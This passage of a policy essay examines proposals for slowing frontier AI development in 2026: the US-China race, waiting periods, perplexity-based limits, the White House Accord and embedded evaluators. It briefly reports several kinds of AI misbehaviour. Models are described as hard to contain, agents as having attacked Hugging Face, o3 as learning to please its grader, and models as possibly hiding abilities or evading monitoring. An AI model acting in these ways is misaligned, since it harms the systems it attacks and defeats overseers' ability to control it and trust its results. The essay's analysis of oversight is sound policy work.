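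Some of the evidence does not fit this explanation. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Coxon gave up his job, and so did Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher. Benton wrote that people at the companies feel trapped because they think less conscientious people will replace them if they stop. It would also be odd for a company that only wanted an advantage to request embedded evaluators, who could expose its own failures.

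The companies' motive matters most for the parts of the plan that would give them new privileges. Governments can accept the warning and still refuse an antitrust waiver broad enough to let companies fix prices or exclude competitors. Sacks's alternative, product liability, would make developers pay for harm their products cause. From 9 December 2026, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will not have to prove negligence. Liability gives companies a reason to avoid ordinary accidents, but it is a weaker deterrent against the largest ones, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction.

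Sacks is right that Anthropic and OpenAI can slow their own work without permission, and both had already paused some of it that summer. But if only those two slowed down, Google, Meta and SpaceX could overtake them. An agreement that covers every frontier developer would be more useful, but it is also the kind most likely to need the government's help.

### How far the United States could slow down alone

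The US government had a different objection. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, because China would not, and nothing else would matter if it pulled ahead. Amodei accepted a version of this argument. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies' lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slowed by more, he wrote, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them and endanger national security.

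Simple arithmetic shows how strict this limit is. If Chinese developers keep working at full speed and American ones slow to a fraction s of their former speed, then

time until the lead runs out = lead ÷ (1 − s)

Suppose American developers have a six-month lead. If they slowed to half speed, the lead would last a year, and they would do six months' worth of normal work in that time. At three-quarters speed, it would last two years, and they would do 18 months' worth. Both slowdowns gain six months, but the gentler one spreads the extra time over a longer period.

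Scher and colleagues also estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company might catch up in six months. Perrigo writes that open models, which anyone can download, are "widely seen" as three to six months behind the ones that attacked Hugging Face. If these estimates are roughly right, the first two steps of Amodei's plan could provide perhaps half a year of the extra year or two he hopes for. The rest would have to come from the third step or from a longer lead.

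A single company has an even shorter lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critical post on LessWrong, CA23 (2026) expects that Anthropic may have less than a month of lead to spend on alignment. To address this, Alexander proposes that companies that take alignment seriously pause together, so that they can use their joint lead over the first company that doesn't take it seriously.

Kokotajlo expects that a slower America would also slow China, which could make the lead last longer. In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also wanted the United States to keep the export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips while it seeks China's cooperation on safety. One critic of Plan A expects that China would reject a deal that preserved American superiority. If so, keeping the controls may make cooperation harder to get. Amodei welcomed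 the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which are a modest start.

Leo Gao's comment on the July statement suggests a reply to Bessent. If the race leads to AI that nobody controls, that AI would be as deadly for the winner as for the loser, so both countries would be better off slowing down together. This is true if a joint slowdown makes catastrophe less likely. Even then, either country might break its promise to slow down.

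Suppose a government gives a score of 100 to a future where its country leads in AI, 0 to a catastrophe, and something in between to a future where its rival leads. If both countries slow down, each has an even chance of leading, and the risk of catastrophe is 5%. If one cheats, it is certain to lead, but the risk of catastrophe is higher. The table shows how high that risk must be before cheating stops being worthwhile.

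| Score for a future in which the rival leads | Expected score if both slow down | Risk at which cheating stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5 | 52.5% |
| 50 | 71 | 29% |
| 80 | 85.5 | 14.5% |

A government that put the risk from racing at 10% would gain by cheating in all three cases. The shared danger gives both countries a reason to make a deal, but they will also need a way to detect cheating unless they think the risk is very high or do not much mind losing the race. Bessent's "nothing else matters" corresponds to the first row, where a deal is hardest to sustain.

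These numbers are also why Gao's point does not by itself justify a unilateral American slowdown. If China will race regardless, its AI would threaten Americans even if the United States stopped. Lifland disagrees about what to try first. He would pause American AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume research only if negotiation failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind.

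### Why Amodei rejects a full pause

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlined possible legislation and described Anthropic's first voluntary limits. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build it safely.

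The argument about authoritarian states applies to a pause by democracies alone. The MIRI treaty and Plan A propose a pause that China also keeps. The argument is a reason to doubt that such a pause is feasible, but not an objection to the pause itself. The benefits of AI are a stronger reason against a pause under a person-affecting view, like the one in Bostrom's model, than under an impersonal one, but even in that model a wait of several years is often worthwhile.

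The remaining belief is that people can build AI safely. Amodei does not claim to have a tested solution, and the leader of alignment science at his company said in September that it had no plan yet for superintelligence. It is reasonable to believe that a problem is solvable before anyone has solved it. But pacing is safe only if researchers find the solution before the companies need it, and they may not, even if the problem is solvable.

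Olle Häggström compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thought Amodei's first essay amounted to slowing to 50, when the only safe choice was to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revised the figure to 85, because Anthropic's first limit on its pace was to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on stronger ones. The comparison assumes that the danger is close and that one developer can stop without another continuing. Amodei would dispute the second assumption more than the first, since his forecast put a very dangerous swarm as little as six months away. He also called the 14-day wait a small first step and an experiment.

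### Doubts inside the companies

Mills reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. She relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, so readers cannot tell how widespread the doubts are, but neither company denied them in its reply. The sources described unreleased models as far more powerful than public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix this. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models, which goes well beyond what Amodei had proposed. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

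OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and cited a delay in training a recent model.

Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies and sell only products built on them. This would make it harder for criminals to misuse the models or for rivals to copy them, but it would also give a few companies exclusive use of the most powerful AI. It would also do little about the danger that had alarmed Amodei. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face attack supports this, since OpenAI said it had never released the model mainly responsible. Speed limits that applied only to public releases would have allowed that test to go ahead.

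## Turning a slowdown into limits that can be measured and checked

The executives who backed a slowdown in September did not say how slow AI development should be, or how anyone could tell whether a company had slowed down. Over the next three months, six companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump, Anthropic adopted a waiting period, and OpenAI proposed limits based on how well its models predict text. Outside evaluators also started work inside Anthropic. These steps define "slower" more clearly, but the companies still do most of the checking themselves.

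### The White House Accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The Accord applies to today's frontier models too, because Trump signed an order the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

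The companies agreed to set up four layers of checks:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
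- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the response.

On 3 December the White House announced deadlines, which Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies are to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may be hired a month before they have a common standard to apply.

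Audits of this kind could expose a company that has no working controls or ignores its own alarms. But the Accord does not limit how capable a model may become or how quickly a company may improve it, and it creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards, and they could use those meetings to negotiate a limit later.

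### A hotline for AI incidents

During President Xi Jinping's visit in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company's systems, as in the attack on Hugging Face, China might think the attack was deliberate, and a prompt explanation over the hotline could prevent retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union created a direct line for similar reasons in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

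But a government can report only what it knows, and OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face attack for several days. The hotline gives neither country a way to inspect the other's data centres or training runs, and it has not yet led to closer cooperation. At the start of October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had refused to do so despite the progress at the summit.

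### A waiting period before AI improves AI

Amodei's November essay outlines a US law with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and of frontier AI development more generally. State laws and the Accord already cover some of the risk assessment and auditing, but the speed limits are new. A company would have to wait a fixed time before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one.

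Parekh reports in *AI* (2026) that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has started with 14. Anthropic's latest delay has moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. Investors did not seem alarmed, since the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement.

A fixed wait between finishing each AI model and using it for research makes little difference while progress is slow, but it could matter a great deal if progress became very fast. Suppose developers need 180 days to build the next generation of AI, and each generation halves the time needed for the one after it. Without a wait, the research times of 180, 90, 45 days and so on add up to 360 days, so in theory developers could build an unlimited number of generations in that time. The table shows how a wait would change this.

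| Wait after each generation | Generations after 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit |
| 14 days | 3 | 27 |
| 60 days | 2 | 7 |
| 90 days | 2 | 5 |

Chip shortages and the time needed for experiments would slow real developers long before they reached such speeds. But the example shows why the length of the wait matters. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 24 new generations in the second year, while the proposed law would allow three to five.

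An inspector could check compliance from records of who used a model and when. The wait would also give evaluators a set period to examine each model before it influenced its successors. But it would not restrict research by older models. A company might also avoid the wait by making many small updates to one model and never declaring a new one, so the law would need to define how much change makes a model new.

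Its prospects in Washington are uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. In the second part of *AI*, Parekh (2026) expects a debate about a federal minimum that states could exceed. But Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules and could veto a bill.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November, the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

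They took their measure from Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods harness the intelligence that comes from a single process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. He would therefore track how good companies are at that process, which is usually measured by perplexity.

During pretraining, a model reads text and assigns a probability to each word fragment that might come next. Perplexity shows how uncertain the model was about the fragments that actually came next. If it gave them probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

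perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose two models read "The ship left port", and each word counts as one fragment.

| Next fragment | Probability from model A | Probability from model B |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| ship | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| left | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| port | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| **Perplexity** | **8** | **4** |

For model A, 4 × 16 × 8 × 8 = 4,096, and the fourth root of 4,096 is 8. On average, model A was as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely fragments, and model B as if it were choosing among four. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 2.08 for model A and 1.39 for model B. A lower number means better prediction.

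Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has tested its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability a model gave the correct next fragment of code rose from 37% to 47%.

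That modest change separates an early chatbot from a system that can produce new mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. A company that chose its next limit today would be guessing which abilities it allowed. Language models are also already better than people at predicting text, so no perplexity score naturally corresponds to human ability.

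Still, a company can measure perplexity at the end of pretraining, before it teaches the model to act as an agent, so it could stop early. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural thing to track and limit. Publishing the figures had a downside for OpenAI, because rivals can see from them how far it has got.

Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. This is another if-then commitment, so someone has to decide whether a company has met the condition. That could become harder as models reveal less of their reasoning. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks.

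### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own loss curve, which also falls over time, and offered to work on shared measures. Each company tests its models on its own code, so people can compare how quickly the curves fall but not the scores.

Kaplan's main objection is that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. He set OpenAI's published losses beside Anthropic's capability index, which combines results from many tests. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these figures:

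| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same problem. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's own curve hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best score on a similar index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, at about the time companies turned to reinforcement learning. A perplexity limit would have detected very little of this acceleration. It might detect more now, because OpenAI's pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of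 OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test contains little text.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that, among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best ones, with a range of 35% to 75%. If other companies' models behaved the same way, a limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress, so that a year's progress would take about 23 months. Ivanov is unsure that the result would carry over, especially once companies had to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

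Companies could also manipulate the score. Kaplan argues that a developer could change how it trains a model so that its loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). This would cost almost nothing. The way a model divides text can also affect the score. If model A split "The ship left port" into six fragments but still gave the whole sentence a probability of 1 in 4,096, its perplexity would be 4 instead of 8. It would then match model B without predicting the sentence any better. A company that wanted its model to look weaker could use longer fragments.

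Dividing the loss by the number of characters would prevent that trick. For a fair comparison, an outside body would also need to test every company's models on the same secret text.

Kaplan's last objection is that companies will put more work into reinforcement learning if they can't improve pretraining, and he thinks reinforcement learning may be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks and has evidence that faulty tasks contributed to recent incidents. In the o3 study, the model's tendency to please its grader grew during reinforcement learning. Kaplan's objection applies mainly to a limit on perplexity alone, and Pachocki had suggested combining perplexity with other measurements.

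### Other yardsticks

Kaplan would add measures of the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Regulators could also limit training compute.

| Measure | What it could detect | What it would leave unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | A stronger model before it learns to act as an agent | Gains from reinforcement learning |
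| Training compute | Very large training runs | Better algorithms |
| Task benchmarks | Improvement from any stage of training | Abilities that nobody tests or that a model hides |
| Ability to evade monitoring | A model that its developer could not supervise | Whether the model would try to escape supervision |
| Speed-up of AI research | The start of recursive self-improvement | Whether the resulting models are aligned |

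Training compute has become a poor guide to a model's ability. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model only above that threshold. Outsiders had usually overestimated the compute. Better algorithms accounted for most of the recent gains, and MIRI added research restrictions to its compute caps to address the same problem. But inspectors can verify compute more easily than the other measures, because large training runs need chips and electricity.

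Individual benchmarks become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%, and the test can no longer separate the best models. Epoch AI avoids this problem by combining many tests into one index, to which it can add harder ones. It also compares the index with training compute to estimate how much progress came from better software. But a ten-point rise has no fixed meaning outside the index, so regulators would still have to decide which score is dangerous.

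The effect of AI on AI research is closest to what Amodei wants to limit, but it is also the hardest to measure. When METR tried to measure it at Anthropic, most of its team concluded that in October 2026 the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, but other assumptions that fitted the data about equally well gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

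Employees said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these reports little weight because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the overall increase in pace, but called that figure subjective.

A law that banned progress at more than twice the normal rate would be very hard to enforce, because the company and the regulator could each use the same evidence to support their case. A waiting period is cruder but easier to check, because an inspector can count the days.

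### What embedded evaluators can see

Most of these measures rely on information that only the companies have. Embedded evaluators could check it without making it public. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun to give METR staff access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*). It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face.

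Six METR employees received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto. But *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings.

METR's study of research speed shows what such access can reveal. Between August and October, the team interviewed researchers and saw internal training data, as well as test scores for unreleased models. It also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. The public cannot see those dates, and a regulator would need them to enforce a waiting period.

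METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which gave a central estimate of just below 2 for the acceleration of research but said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR could therefore tell the public that the company was less certain than it had sounded.

METR could not show the public why, because Anthropic had removed so much of the evidence. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been removed and which findings this affected. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. Brinsa reports that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR had also worked from records and interviews, without trying the unreleased models itself.

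Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify people with such ties, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison, by contrast, have legal authority. METR contradicted Anthropic on the research threshold, which is some evidence of independence, but it had no authority to do more than publish its disagreement.

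Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that her own profession lacks the kind of settled rules that financial auditors use to check a company's accounts. Nobody has a settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and models may simply have learned to pass the alignment tests. She wants the evidence to be public so that scientists can work out what a good standard would be. Until they do, an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedure, but not that the procedure makes its models safe.

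Thieves can also target evaluators. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) reports that attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public AI models in March, and probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Such attacks could matter more if evaluators held more secrets.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who will tell them where to look. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

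The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

OpenAI has not given outsiders enough evidence to settle the matter, and both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reason to control who shares its secrets, and a researcher could break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something important. Even if OpenAI was entirely justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they say to METR. An evaluator would find this hard to detect, because a cautious employee and one with nothing to report may give the same answer.

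A company could reduce the problem by stating in advance what its staff may tell evaluators, letting them speak without a manager present, and having someone outside the company review any dismissal that involves such a conversation. The companies could include these protections in the minimum standards due in January.
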